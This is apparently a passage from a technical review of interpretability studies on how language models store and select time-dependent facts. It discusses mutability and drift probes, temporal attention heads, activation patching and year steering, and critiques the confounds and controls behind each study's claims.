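The fixed facts with several answers serve as a control. Mutable facts also have several answers in the training text, so a probe that separates prime ministers from birthplaces might only be detecting the number of answers. The two classes match fairly well in that number, with the median relation having 2.7 answers per subject in the control class and 2.6 in the mutable class.

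Fierro and colleagues first compared the confidence of six models, each with 7 billion parameters. They defined confidence as the probability of the first token of the model's answer.

| Model | Fixed, one answer | Fixed, several answers | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
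| Falcon | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Falcon Instruct | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Every model was least confident about mutable facts. The drop from the first column to the second is unsurprising, because a model that could name any of Germany's neighbours has to divide the probability among them. The further drop for mutable facts, of 0.04 to 0.13, suggests that the models treat them differently.

The suggestion is weak because the models' low confidence on mutable facts could come from poor knowledge alone. Their average F1 was 17 to 32 on mutable facts, against 45 to 51 on fixed facts with several answers. The subjects of the mutable facts are also more obscure, with Wikipedia pages in 65 languages on average, compared with 103.

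### Probing for mutability

The probes give better evidence. Fierro and colleagues gave each model complete statements, such as one naming Toni Nadal as Rafael Nadal's head coach, and took the last layer's residual-stream vector at the final token. They trained one linear probe on these vectors to separate mutable facts from fixed facts with one answer, and another to separate mutable facts from fixed facts with several answers.

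The researchers trained each probe on six relations, three of them mutable, and tested it on relations absent from its training. For example, a probe whose mutable training relations were heads of government, head coaches and places of work had to classify record labels and homes as mutable. The probes' accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.89. A simple classifier given only the words of the sentence templates scored 0.64 when the fixed facts had one answer and 0.60 when they had several.

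The study's main measure is description length, because accuracy does not show how difficult the labels were for the probe to learn. Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which of 6,230 statements are mutable. Both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. There are two possible labels, so sending them one by one takes one bit each, or 6,230 bits in total.

The sender can do better by using a probe. The first block of labels still costs one bit each. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and its predictions make the next block cheaper to send. They retrain after every block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label costs 0.15 bits if the probe gave it 90% and 3.3 bits if the probe gave it 10%. The total is

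L = t₀ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | xⱼ)

where t₀ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over every later label yⱼ with its activations xⱼ. A small total means that a probe learns the distinction well from few examples.

For LLaMA, the 6,230 labels took 610 bits, about a tenth of the number needed without a probe. As a control, the researchers assigned "mutable" and "fixed" to the relations at random, and the labels then took 4,880 bits. For all six models, the true labels took fewer bits with a probe than without one, and fewer than the random labels. The gap between true and random labels was smallest for Alpaca, at 453 bits and 901 bits. With only six training relations, a random assignment can be easy to learn by chance.

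Fierro and colleagues also checked whether the probes were just detecting obscure subjects. They sorted the test facts by how many Wikipedia editions cover the subject. In one group of 964 fixed and 840 mutable facts, a rule that called every obscure subject mutable would have been right 46% of the time. The probes were right roughly 85% to 95% of the time.

The type of answer is harder to rule out as an explanation. Two of the three mutable relations in the training set have people as answers, and none of the fixed ones do, so a probe might have learned to classify a statement as mutable if it ends in a person's name. By a rough count that is not from the paper, this rule would be right for four of the eight mutable relations in the test set and nearly all the fixed ones, an accuracy of about 0.7. Most of the probes did clearly better, so they probably learned something more general, but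 on fixed facts with several answers, the probe for Llama 2 Chat scored 0.74, which is close to what the rule would achieve.

Most of the six models also accepted a contradicting statement in the prompt more readily when the fact was mutable, which suggests that the distinction affects their answers as well as their activations. However, these results concern only kinds of fact, because MuLan labels whole relations. Every question about a head of government has the same label, whether the current one took office last month or ten years ago.

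### A probe for changes after training

Elbadry and colleagues describe drift as a property of a stored fact that a probe can read from the residual stream, separately from whether the answer is correct and how uncertain the model is. They tested six instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on their dataset of 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners.

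The probe's training labels depend on each model's cutoff. According to the paper's appendix, a question counts as drifted if the correct officeholder for the year it asks about took office after the cutoff. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose cutoff is September 2022, a question about Pennsylvania's governor in 2024 is drifted because Josh Shapiro took office in January 2023, but the same question about 2021 is not. This rule is narrower than the paper's formula for drift, which ignores the year in the question.

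The researchers let each model answer and took the residual-stream vector at the first non-blank token of the answer. They trained a linear probe on these vectors at every layer and reported the result from the best layer. The five best layers differed by at most 0.007 in AUROC, so the choice among them made little difference. They kept a fifth of the facts for testing, and no fact appeared in both the training and test sets.

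A probe can do well on these labels by using the year in the prompt. For example, no question about 2015 can be labeled drifted, because whoever held the office then took it before the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues call this the calendar-token confound. To reduce it, they trained and tested a second set of probes only on questions about years after the cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after cutoff | 95% interval for the latter |
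|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.927–0.971 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.929 | 0.895–0.955 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.932 | 0.901–0.962 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.854 | 0.783–0.918 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.739–0.888 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.780–0.905 |

The restriction lowered AUROC by 0.07 on average. The paper treats this as an upper limit on how much the year had helped, but the year still varies among the remaining questions. Counting whole calendar years, the rule leaves 2023 to 2026 for Llama 2 and only 2025 and 2026 for Qwen and the two Gemma models. More offices will have changed hands by 2026 than by 2023, so a probe can still improve its score by using the year. Scores are highest for the model with the longest period and lowest for the three with the shortest.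 This pattern is consistent with a remaining effect of the year, but a longer period also gives the probe more drifted examples to learn from.

### Why uncertainty and correctness methods fail

Elbadry and colleagues compared their probe with existing methods for detecting wrong answers, again on questions about years after the cutoff. Some methods measure uncertainty in the output. One uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Another uses semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling ten answers and measuring how much they differ in meaning. Other methods use the model's activations, such as SAPLMA, a small neural network trained to tell true statements from false ones.

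These methods had mean AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57 for drift, compared with 0.89 for the drift probe. A small neural network trained on the drift labels reached 0.82. Most of the probe's advantage therefore comes from training on those labels, and much less comes from its form.

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the failure occurs because drift lies in a direction of the residual stream orthogonal to correctness and uncertainty, so no method based on those two can detect it. Their counts show that the models answered most questions wrongly whether or not the fact had drifted. This may explain the failure more simply, but they do not discuss it.

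Llama 2 answered only 279 of its 2,020 undrifted questions correctly, or 14%. Imagine a perfect detector of wrong answers. It would flag every wrong answer about a drifted fact, but also 86% of the answers about undrifted facts. For a detector that only says yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of positives it flags and the share of negatives it leaves alone:

(1.00 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.57

The same calculation gives 0.54 to 0.62 for the six models. A method that detects correctness perfectly could therefore still score near chance for drift. The counts cover all years, and the share of correct answers may differ for the years after the cutoff. Even so, a low score is weak evidence about geometry unless the models answer most questions about undrifted facts correctly.

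The paper is also inconsistent on this point. One of its figures shows the correctness probe for Mistral with an AUROC of 0.71 for drift, well above chance. The same figure shows 0.99 for the drift probe, which is higher than either of that probe's test scores, so the figure may include facts from the training portion.

Uncertainty differs on average between kinds of answer, but the ranges overlap. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about undrifted facts, 1.99 for outdated answers naming someone who had left before the cutoff, and 2.93 for invented answers about drifted facts. When the researchers flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy, they missed 55% of those outdated answers, and 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer. A system that searched the web only when entropy was high would therefore miss many outdated names.

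### Tests of independence

Elbadry and colleagues support the geometric claim with five tests. The simplest compares the directions that the probes learned. Each linear probe has a vector of weights w, and the cosine between two of them,

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|),

is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Between the drift probe and the other two, the cosine was at most 0.136 in absolute value. The original probes used a penalty that sets many weights to zero, which could produce low cosines by itself, so the researchers obtained this figure from probes without that penalty.

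But low cosines are normal in such large spaces. The residual stream of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions there typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A right angle also doesn't show that two directions concern different things. *When and How Long?* (2026) tested a model on calculating the time between calendar dates. A probe could recover the day of the year from the model's activations, but removing the probe's direction did not affect the answers. Removing a four-dimensional subspace found by distributed alignment search destroyed the model's performance. The angle between the probe's direction and this subspace was no different from that between random subspaces, although both concerned the same dates.

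The second test measures how the probes' scores correlate. The drift score's correlation with the correctness score ranged from −0.02 to −0.12, and its correlation with the uncertainty score was at most 0.20 in absolute value. Most of the correlations with uncertainty were statistically significant, but they were weaker than those between correctness and uncertainty, which ranged from −0.13 to −0.40.

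For the third test, the researchers removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from each activation vector h and trained a new drift probe on the remainder:

h⊥ = h − W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀh

Here W is a matrix whose columns are the two unwanted directions. If the drift probe had depended on those directions, its AUROC should have dropped, but it changed by at most 0.001. A fourth test removed ten directions for correctness or uncertainty, one after another, and the drift probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.013.

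The tests behind those results failed to detect a relationship that is known to exist. Correctness and uncertainty are related, as Elbadry and colleagues expect and the correlations confirm, yet removing ten directions for one changed the AUROC for the other by at most 0.020. Models seem to encode such information in so many dimensions that a new probe can still find it after the removal. The change of 0.012 for drift and correctness in Llama 3.1 therefore does not show that the two are independent.

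The fifth test computes the drift direction without a trained probe, by subtracting the average activation for undrifted questions from the average for drifted ones. Directions computed this way overlap with the corresponding ones for correctness and uncertainty, with absolute cosines between 0.09 and 0.60. Elbadry and colleagues argue that some shared feature, such as how unfamiliar the subject is, shifts all the averages, and that a trained probe filters it out. They may be right, but then drifted questions also differ from undrifted ones in ways unrelated to a change of holder.

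### How a model could signal a change it never learned about

The claim about drift faces a more basic objection, which the paper does not address in this form. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the prompt, and its weights depend on text written before the end of training. Apart from the few later events that tuning data may mention, the weights cannot record a change that happened after the cutoff. The information about which offices changed hands comes from the probe's labels, which the researchers took from the April 2026 copy of Wikidata.

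When the probe detects drift in a fact outside its training set, it must therefore be making a kind of forecast. It finds features in the new fact's activations that went with later change in the labelled facts. Some of these features may be very crude, but others may reflect real warnings in the training text. For example, Tom Wolf was serving his second and last consecutive term as governor of Pennsylvania in 2022, so a model trained that September could have learned that he would soon leave office.

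One possible cue is how often posts of a given kind turn over. Football clubs change coaches frequently, while companies tend to keep the same owner for longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set has 100 questions about coaches, of which 80 have drifted, and 100 about owners, of which 10 have. A probe recognises only the topic and gives every coach a higher score than every owner. There are 90 × 110 = 9,900 pairs of a drifted and an undrifted question. In 80 × 90 = 7,200 of them, the drifted question is about a coach and the other about an owner, so the probe ranks them correctly. In another 80 × 20 + 10 × 90 = 2,500 pairs, both questions are on the same topic, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is

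(7,200 + 1,250) / 9,900 = 0.85

This is within the range that Elbadry and colleagues report, yet the probe in this example learned nothing about any particular club or company. Making sure that no fact appears in both the training and test sets does not prevent this, because all four relations still appear in both. The real rates of change could be more alike than in this example, and the topic would then help less. The paper does not give the rates for each relation, and none of its baselines uses the relation, the year or the wording of the question.

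Turnover also varies within a relation. One club may have had eight coaches in ten years and another only two, and a model that has learned the coaches' names could represent this difference. This is plausible because Fierro and colleagues show that models separate changeable kinds of fact from fixed ones. A drift probe might be detecting a finer version of the same distinction.

A related cue is how long the last known holder had served. A coach appointed in August 2022 is more likely to still be in the job a year later than a mayor who was then near the end of a second term. If a model has learned roughly when each started, a probe could use that to predict who would leave.

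The answer itself might help too, because the researchers take the activations just as the model begins to write the name. "Toshiba" shows that the question is about a company. Activations for a person's name can also reflect what the model has learned about that person's age or career. Some names may appear in both the training and test sets, because the split separates facts but not holders. Thomas Tuchel coached Paris Saint-Germain, Chelsea and Bayern Munich, so he could be the model's answer for one club in the training set and another in the test set. This overlap probably matters less than turnover, because few holders appear in several facts.

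The number of invented answers also makes it hard to interpret the result as a sign that a stored fact has expired. Of Llama 2's 1,219 wrong answers about drifted facts, 864 (71%) did not name anyone who had ever held the post. Across the six models, the share ranged from 52% to 86%. In many of these cases, the model may never have stored a holder's name that could become outdated, but the question still counts as a positive example for the probe. There may be exceptions, since Calderon and colleagues distinguish missing facts from unrecalled ones, which a model has stored but does not produce.

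Elbadry and colleagues answer one version of the objection, that the probe only detects when the model names a former holder. If so, it would also give high scores to outdated answers about facts that had not drifted. For Llama 2, however, former holders scored an average of +4.1 when the fact had drifted and −5.7 when it had not. The other five models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 4.2 to 5.2 points. This is good evidence that the probe does not just detect outdated names. The probe could still be detecting turnover or time served, because those cues would also be stronger, on average, for the facts that later changed.

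### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues' main reply is an experiment with pairs of models. They chose facts whose holder changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's. They gave both models the same prompt and scored each model's activations with its own drift probe. If the probe detects what the model has learned, the model with the earlier cutoff should score higher.

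The table shows the results for five of the twelve pairs. The last column gives the probability that the model with the earlier cutoff has the higher score.

| Earlier and later model | Months between cutoffs | Questions | Earlier model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Mistral | 12 | 618 | 0.998 |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 | 15 | 742 | 0.995 |
| Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 | 21 | 985 | 0.992 |
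| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 6 | 241 | 0.975 |
| Mistral and Llama 3.1 | 3 | 128 | 0.992 |

In the seven pairs in the main text, the opposite pattern, a positive score for the later model and a negative one for the earlier, occurred in at most 0.2% of cases. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that this rules out every explanation based on the input, including the relation, the year in the question and the subject's familiarity, because these are the same for both models.

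The prompts are identical, but the researchers trained each probe on labels based on its own model's cutoff. The first probe therefore learned to give facts like these a high score, and the second learned to give them a low one. A control could train two probes on the same model, one with labels for a cutoff of September 2022 and the other with labels for June 2024. Questions about offices that changed hands in 2023 would have positive labels for the first probe and negative labels for the second. The two probes could then give opposite scores to the same activations, even though the model's knowledge had not changed. This control would take little compute and would show how much of the result comes from the labels, but the paper does not report it.

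The comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen probably includes facts on which the researchers had also trained the probes. It uses 985 questions, but a fifth of the 3,511 questions is only about 702, and the restriction to later years should make the probes' test sets smaller still. At least 283 of the 985 questions must therefore lie outside the test set. The researchers could have avoided this overlap by training several probes and scoring each fact with one that had not been trained on it, but the paper describes no such procedure. A linear probe with thousands of weights can fit its training labels almost perfectly, which would explain values as high as 0.998 even if the probes did not generalise to new facts.

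Five of the twelve pairs include Llama 2, so those five are not statistically independent. In the appendix, the researchers left them out and found probabilities of at least 0.975 in the other seven, which answers the worry that the result depends on one unusual model. They do not report there whether the probes had been trained on the facts they scored.

The result also seems too good for a low score to mean that the later model has learned of the change. Qwen answered only 8% of undrifted questions correctly (261 of 3,195). It may have stored more than it could produce, but it is unlikely to have learned of nearly every change of mayor or coach in the 985 questions where it is the later model. Mistral and Llama 3.1 have cutoffs only three months apart, so knowledge could explain the 0.992 only if Llama 3.1 had learned of almost every change in the last three months before its cutoff. Training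 data tends to contain too little about recent events for that, as Zhao and colleagues suspected with Llama 2.

### Removing and adding the drift direction

To test whether the model uses the information a probe can read, Elbadry and colleagues altered its activations. For the direction of the change, they took the average activation for outdated answers about drifted facts and subtracted the average for correct answers about undrifted ones, using only questions about heads of government. They did not use the direction their probe had learned.

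Removing this direction changed none of 300 answers for Llama 2 and 4% to 9% of answers for the three other models tested. The models do not seem to depend on the direction to produce a name, whatever it represents. In this respect, the result resembles the one in *When and How Long?*.

Adding the direction had a larger effect. On questions with outdated answers, it lowered the logit of the outdated name (its score before the model turns scores into probabilities) by 1.7 to 6.5 in five models. The logit of the current holder's name rose by 0.03 to 4.0. In Llama 2, the outdated name's logit fell by 3.5, but the current holder's barely changed, rising by 0.03.

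The added vector was as long as the average residual-stream vector, which is a very large disturbance. Hossain and colleagues found that even random vectors can change the preferred answer, but Elbadry and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors. They report that subtracting the direction lowered the scores of both the outdated and the current holder, and they argue that a random disturbance would not produce such an orderly difference. It is hard to tell how orderly the difference is without that comparison.

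The direction also affected answers that were not outdated. In three of five models, adding it lowered the scores of correct names for undrifted facts and raised those of past holders. In four of five, it lowered the scores of invented names and raised that of the current holder. The researchers therefore conclude that the direction represents "holder competition", the degree to which the question also activates other names, rather than outdatedness itself.

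This claim is more modest than the one in the paper's abstract and easier to believe, because a model can represent several competing names without any information about events after its cutoff. But competition between names should be strongest for posts that have had many holders, which are also the posts most likely to get a new holder. On this reading, the steering result fits the turnover explanation at least as well as it fits a separate signal for drift.

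Unforeseeable changes would help to decide between the two explanations. Researchers could take officeholders who died suddenly after a model's cutoff and match each with someone who held the same kind of post, had served about as long and stayed on. They would ask about both in the same year and use only facts absent from the probe's training. A probe that detects turnover or time served should score no better than chance on these pairs. If it scored well above chance, the most likely cause would be an error in the matching or the data, since nothing in the model's training data could show which of the two officeholders would die.

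## How a date in the question selects an answer

A model completing "In 1999, the president of South Korea was" should name Kim Dae-jung. For 2004 the answer is Roh Moo-hyun, and for 2009 it is Lee Myung-bak. The three prompts differ only in the year, which comes several tokens before the point where the model predicts a name. To get all three right, the model has to carry information about the year to that point and use it to choose among the names it has stored. One widely cited study attributes this to a few attention heads, but later experiments suggest that the information takes several paths at once.

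### Comparing dated and undated facts

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads that a model uses for dated facts but not for other facts. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. They used eight dated facts from Wikidata: the teams of the footballers Nicolas Anelka and David Beckham, the presidents of Argentina and South Korea, the chief executives of Hewlett-Packard and Chrysler, and the defence budgets of the United States and China. They asked about each fact for the years 1999, 2004 and 2009.

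They compared these with four kinds of undated facts, some of which help rule out simpler explanations. Questions about Roman numerals and the sides of geometric shapes involve numbers but no dates. Questions about the colour of fruit begin with "On the inside", a condition unrelated to time. The fourth kind assigns objects to broader classes.

For each fact and year, Park and colleagues treated the model as a network. Its nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, plus the input and the output, and an edge is a connection through which one node's output reaches another. They scored each edge e by how much log-probability the right answer loses when that edge is removed:

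S(e, T) = log p(o | s, r, T) − log p₋ₑ(o | s, r, T)

Here s is the subject, r the relation, T the year and o the right answer for that year, and p₋ₑ is the probability without the edge. Suppose a model gives "Roh" a probability of 40% for 2004, and 36% after an edge is removed. The score is ln(0.40/0.36), or about 0.105, just above the threshold of 0.1 for keeping an edge. Testing every edge separately would take far too many runs, so the researchers used EAP-IG, a method that estimates the scores from gradients. It compares each prompt with one for a year that has a different answer.

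The edges and nodes that remain form a circuit. In Llama 2, the circuits for dated facts had 42 nodes and 87 edges on average. Most of the MLPs in them also appeared in the circuits for undated facts, but a few attention heads appeared in almost every dated circuit and in no undated one. Park and colleagues call these temporal heads. They found two in Llama 2 (head 0 in layer 15 and head 3 in layer 18), one in Qwen (head 15 in layer 17) and one in Phi-3 (head 13 in layer 10). They also found several more in Llama 2 that appeared in only 70–80% of the dated circuits, which they call backup temporal heads.

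The circuits capture only part of how the models use a date. The researchers rated each circuit from 0 to 100 as 100 × e^(−R), where R is the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that the circuit loses. The dated circuits averaged 55 for Llama 2, 41 for Qwen and 67 for Phi-3. A single circuit rated 55 loses about 60% of the preference.

### Switching the heads off

Park and colleagues then ablated the temporal heads and measured the effect on a larger set of 387 dated cases. They compared the right answer only with the other candidates from the same period, such as presidents in other years. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, before and after the ablation.

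| Facts | Llama 2 | Qwen1.5 | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dated facts | 29.7 → 25.6 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 35.4 → 26.0 |
| Presidents | 80.7 → 75.6 | 57.2 → 49.4 | 72.1 → 69.6 |
| Chief executives | 27.5 → 21.3 | 19.6 → 16.6 | 30.8 → 30.7 |
| Athletes' teams | 41.9 → 40.0 | 32.4 → 32.0 | 24.4 → 24.8 |
| Highest-grossing films | 23.1 → 9.4 | 16.7 → 10.8 | 21.4 → 21.6 |
| Defence budgets | 13.5 → 13.3 | 11.5 → 10.3 | 73.7 → 11.5 |
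| GDP | 10.4 → 10.7 | 9.6 → 9.5 | 12.2 → 11.7 |
| Inflation | 10.8 → 9.3 | 10.0 → 10.3 | 13.5 → 11.8 |
| Undated facts | 61.8 → 61.7 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 59.8 → 60.6 |

On questions that included a date, Llama 2 kept 86% of its original probability for the right answer, Qwen 88% and Phi-3 73%. If these heads carry the date to the answer, other components must carry it too.

Phi-3's larger drop comes almost entirely from defence budgets. Without that category, its average would have fallen from 29.1% to 28.4%. The original 73.7% on defence budgets is odd, because the same model did little better than chance on GDP, where guessing among the eleven yearly figures from 1999 to 2009 would score about 9%. A model this small is unlikely to have memorised defence spending year by year while knowing almost nothing about GDP, so the format of the answers may explain the result.

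Near-chance scores also make the averages understate the effect on facts the models knew. Llama 2 and Qwen knew almost nothing about GDP, inflation or defence budgets, so their scores on those topics had little room to fall. For presidents, the probability of the right answer fell by 5.1 points in Llama 2 and 7.8 in Qwen.

The effect also varied by year. On questions about South Korea's president, switching off Llama 2's head in layer 18 did more damage for 2004 than for 2002. Wrong answers became especially likely around 2002–2003 and 2007–2008, close to the handovers of February 2003 and February 2008.

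The main weakness is that neither the paper nor its appendix reports a control that switches off one or two randomly chosen heads among the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B. The stable scores on undated facts show that the ablation did not damage the model in general. But Park and colleagues chose these heads partly because they were absent from the circuits for undated facts, so some of that stability follows from the selection.

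The dated questions are also mostly about people and organisations, while the undated ones are about fruit, shapes and numerals. The heads might therefore help with any question about a person, dated or not. TriviaQA has many questions about people, and F1 there fell by at most 0.6 points, which is evidence against this explanation. However, F1 only measures the written answer, so it could miss a drop of a few points in probability. Undated questions about the same subjects, such as Beckham's birthplace, would be a better comparison.

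### Indirect dates and edited answers

Park and colleagues also replaced the year with a description, such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" for 2004. The same heads contributed, though less than with a written year and sometimes below the threshold of 0.1. This suggests that the heads do more than copy digits. The evidence is weaker than for written years, because the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour less well (a rating of 40 for presidents) and Park and colleagues describe no ablation with indirect dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues, by contrast, found that phrases naming an event did not lead models to the right verb tense.

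In the last experiment, the researchers tried to correct wrong answers by strengthening a single head. They took prompts that the model had answered correctly for a given year and recorded the head's value vector at the date, which is the information the head can copy from there to later tokens. They averaged these vectors, multiplied the average by 1, 3 or 6, and added it at the date in a prompt that the model had answered wrongly. In one case, Llama 2 had answered that Russia's president in 2009 was Vladimir Putin, and after the change it correctly named Dmitry Medvedev.

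They repeated this for every head and counted the successes. In Llama 2, the temporal head in layer 18 had the most, and one of the backup heads also ranked near the top. Qwen's temporal head also came first, but the method had little effect in Phi-3. This comparison is better evidence than the ablation that the heads in Llama 2 and Qwen are special. But it shows only that strengthening a head, sometimes to several times its normal strength, can change an answer. It doesn't show how much the model relies on that head in ordinary use.

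### Following the year through the layers

Elbadry and colleagues, whose drift probe is a separate part of the same paper, used activation patching to find where a model holds information about the year at each layer. They paired prompts that were identical except for the year and had different right answers. In the British case, the first prompt might say 2018 (Theresa May) and the second 2021 (Boris Johnson). They copied the vector at one token and one layer from the first run into the second, and measured how far the model's preference moved from Johnson to May:

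recovery = (d_patched − d_second) / (d_first − d_second)

Here d is the logit of "May" minus the logit of "Johnson". If d is 4 for the first prompt, −2 for the second and 1 after patching, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5. A recovery of 1 means copying the single vector restored the whole preference.

In Llama 2, copying the vectors at the year itself gave a recovery of about 1 up to layer 15 of 32, but less than 0.05 from layer 19 onwards. By then, the information about the year had already passed to later tokens, so changing the vectors at the year had little effect. The table shows where the information went, with the layer of the highest recovery in brackets.

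| Model | Prompt pairs | Last token of the subject | Final token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75 | 1.06 (27) | 0.94 (31) |
| Mistral 7B | 93 | 0.94 (20) | 0.84 (31) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 0.01 (16) | 0.97 (31) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77 | 0.01 (21) | 1.00 (27) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 133 | 0.01 (27) | 0.97 (41) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 33 | 0.01 (17) | 0.86 (25) |

In Llama 2 and Mistral, the information gathers at the end of the subject, for example at "Kingdom" in "United Kingdom". Elbadry and colleagues describe three stages. Attention heads in layers 6 to 15 write the year into the subject's vector, MLPs in layers 16 to 19 use it to select a holder, and heads in the last few layers carry the selection to the end of the prompt. They report that recovery at the subject rises from 0.13 to 1.29 in the second stage in Llama 2, but their summary gives a maximum of 1.06, so the exact values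 may be unreliable.

Park and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Llama 2 by a different method. They disturbed the model's activations for a question about Lionel Messi's team, then restored them piece by piece. Restoring the activations for the subject and the year together did the most to recover the answer, mainly in layers 10 to 20. They concluded that the model treats a subject in a given year almost as a separate entity.

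In the other four models, the subject seems to play no part, and Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the information gathers at the final token. The final-token figures are weak evidence for this, because in all six models they come from the last layer, where patching restores the answer no matter how the information arrived. The near-zero recovery at the subject is more informative.

Elbadry and colleagues attribute the difference to the chat format. In the four models, a header of four to six tokens separates the question from the answer, and the information may collect in those tokens instead. This is plausible, but the models also differ in family, training data and age. Running one model with and without the header would test whether the header is responsible.

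The final step in choosing a name looks much the same whether the name is outdated or invented. Elbadry and colleagues measured how much each layer's MLP raised the logit of the model's answer, then averaged the results for each kind of error. The layer-by-layer patterns for the two errors had correlations of 0.82 to 1.00 and peaked at the same layer. These correlations are a poor measure of how similar the errors are, because they would also be high if the same late layers contributed most to every answer, right or wrong.

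### Adding a year to an undated question

If a model's activations carry information about the year, researchers should be able to supply the year by changing the activations, without writing a date in the prompt. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) tested this in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The smallest model answered Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021, when asked for the current prime minister of Japan. When the researchers steered its activations towards 2022, it answered Fumio Kishida, who held the office that year.

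The steering vector consists of the model's activations at a chosen layer when it processes a short text such as "2022". These are multiplied by 4 and added, at the same layer, to the activations of the first tokens of an undated prompt. Another version uses several layers and a smaller multiple at each. Other variants use the text "The year is 2022", or subtract the activations for the word "recent" from those for the year. None of these methods requires training or a set of example answers.

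The main test covers the heads of government of over 175 countries. The table gives F1 scores against the correct answer for the target year.

| Llama 2 | Target year | Undated question | Year in the question | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2010 | 18.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| 7B | 2020 | 52.3 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| 13B | 2010 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 56.1 |
| 13B | 2020 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| 70B | 2010 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
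| 70B | 2020 | 43.4 | 68.3 | 69.4 |

The large gains for 2010 are unlikely to come from a random disturbance, which would not shift the answers toward whichever year the researchers chose. Steering also left the F1 score against each question's best-matching year about the same (70.2 before and 71.4 to 76.6 after, for the 7B model), so it probably changed which stored answers the model chose without erasing any.

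Steering's advantage over writing the year in the question is less certain. Govindan and colleagues report steering's best score across three kinds of text and many layers, but they tried only one wording of the dated question. On the full TAQA test set of 9,000 questions, they used a kind of steering that had done well in smaller tests. For 2022, the 70B model scored 13.0 with no year in the question, 16.0 with the year and 19.1 with steering. Fine-tuning towards the year, the method of Zhao and colleagues, gave 17.7, although the researchers had the resources for only a partial form of it at this size. For the 13B model, fine-tuning scored 13.7 and steering 12.9.

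Steering worked only in the earlier layers, roughly 4 to 14 in the 7B and 13B models and 9 to 24 in the 70B model. When the researchers added the vector in later layers, the model gave its usual answer. They suggest that late layers only refine a prediction the model has already made. Another possible explanation is that the vector sits at the start of the prompt, so it can affect the answer only in layers where later tokens still attend to that position.

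*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026), from the same group, examines the MLPs. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found 31 features in layers 4 to 7 that were active on years in general. Reversing these features on questions about 2020 lowered F1 from 0.91 to 0.38. Reversing 31 random features also did noticeable damage, lowering F1 to 0.74, but the larger drop shows that the chosen features have a specific effect. The evidence for the temporal heads lacks this kind of control. Strengthening features for a single year had a much weaker effect. For 2020, it raised F1 on undated questions from 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.35 when the year was written in the question.

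### One mechanism or several

The studies of temporal heads, year-token patching and steering all include Llama 2 7B, and their results for that model fit together. Steering at the start of the prompt works up to about layer 14. Patching the year changes the answer up to layer 15 but has little effect from layer 19 onward. The temporal heads are in layers 15 and 18, where information about the year is moving to later tokens. The three studies could therefore be describing parts of one process, in which early layers represent the year, attention heads copy it to the subject and later layers select the holder.

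Nobody has tested the connection directly. One could switch off the two temporal heads and check whether patching the year still changes the subject's vector. It probably would, given how much dated recall survives without those heads. They may be two of many that copy the year.

Evidence from other models also suggests that the year affects the answer through more than one path. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* reports experiments on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers stopped chosen tokens from reading the year and measured how much the model still preferred the right answer to the answer for another year. Part of the preference remained when only the subject could read the year, and also when only the final token could. The sum of these two effects was within 5% of the effect of allowing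 both in three models, and within 7% in the fourth. The two paths together accounted for 69–90% of the year's total effect.

The share of the combined effect that came through the subject depended on the kind of fact. It was 64–75% for positions a person held, but only 20–46% for athletes' teams. Temporal heads chosen using a mixture of facts about footballers, presidents and budgets may therefore serve different functions for different kinds of fact.

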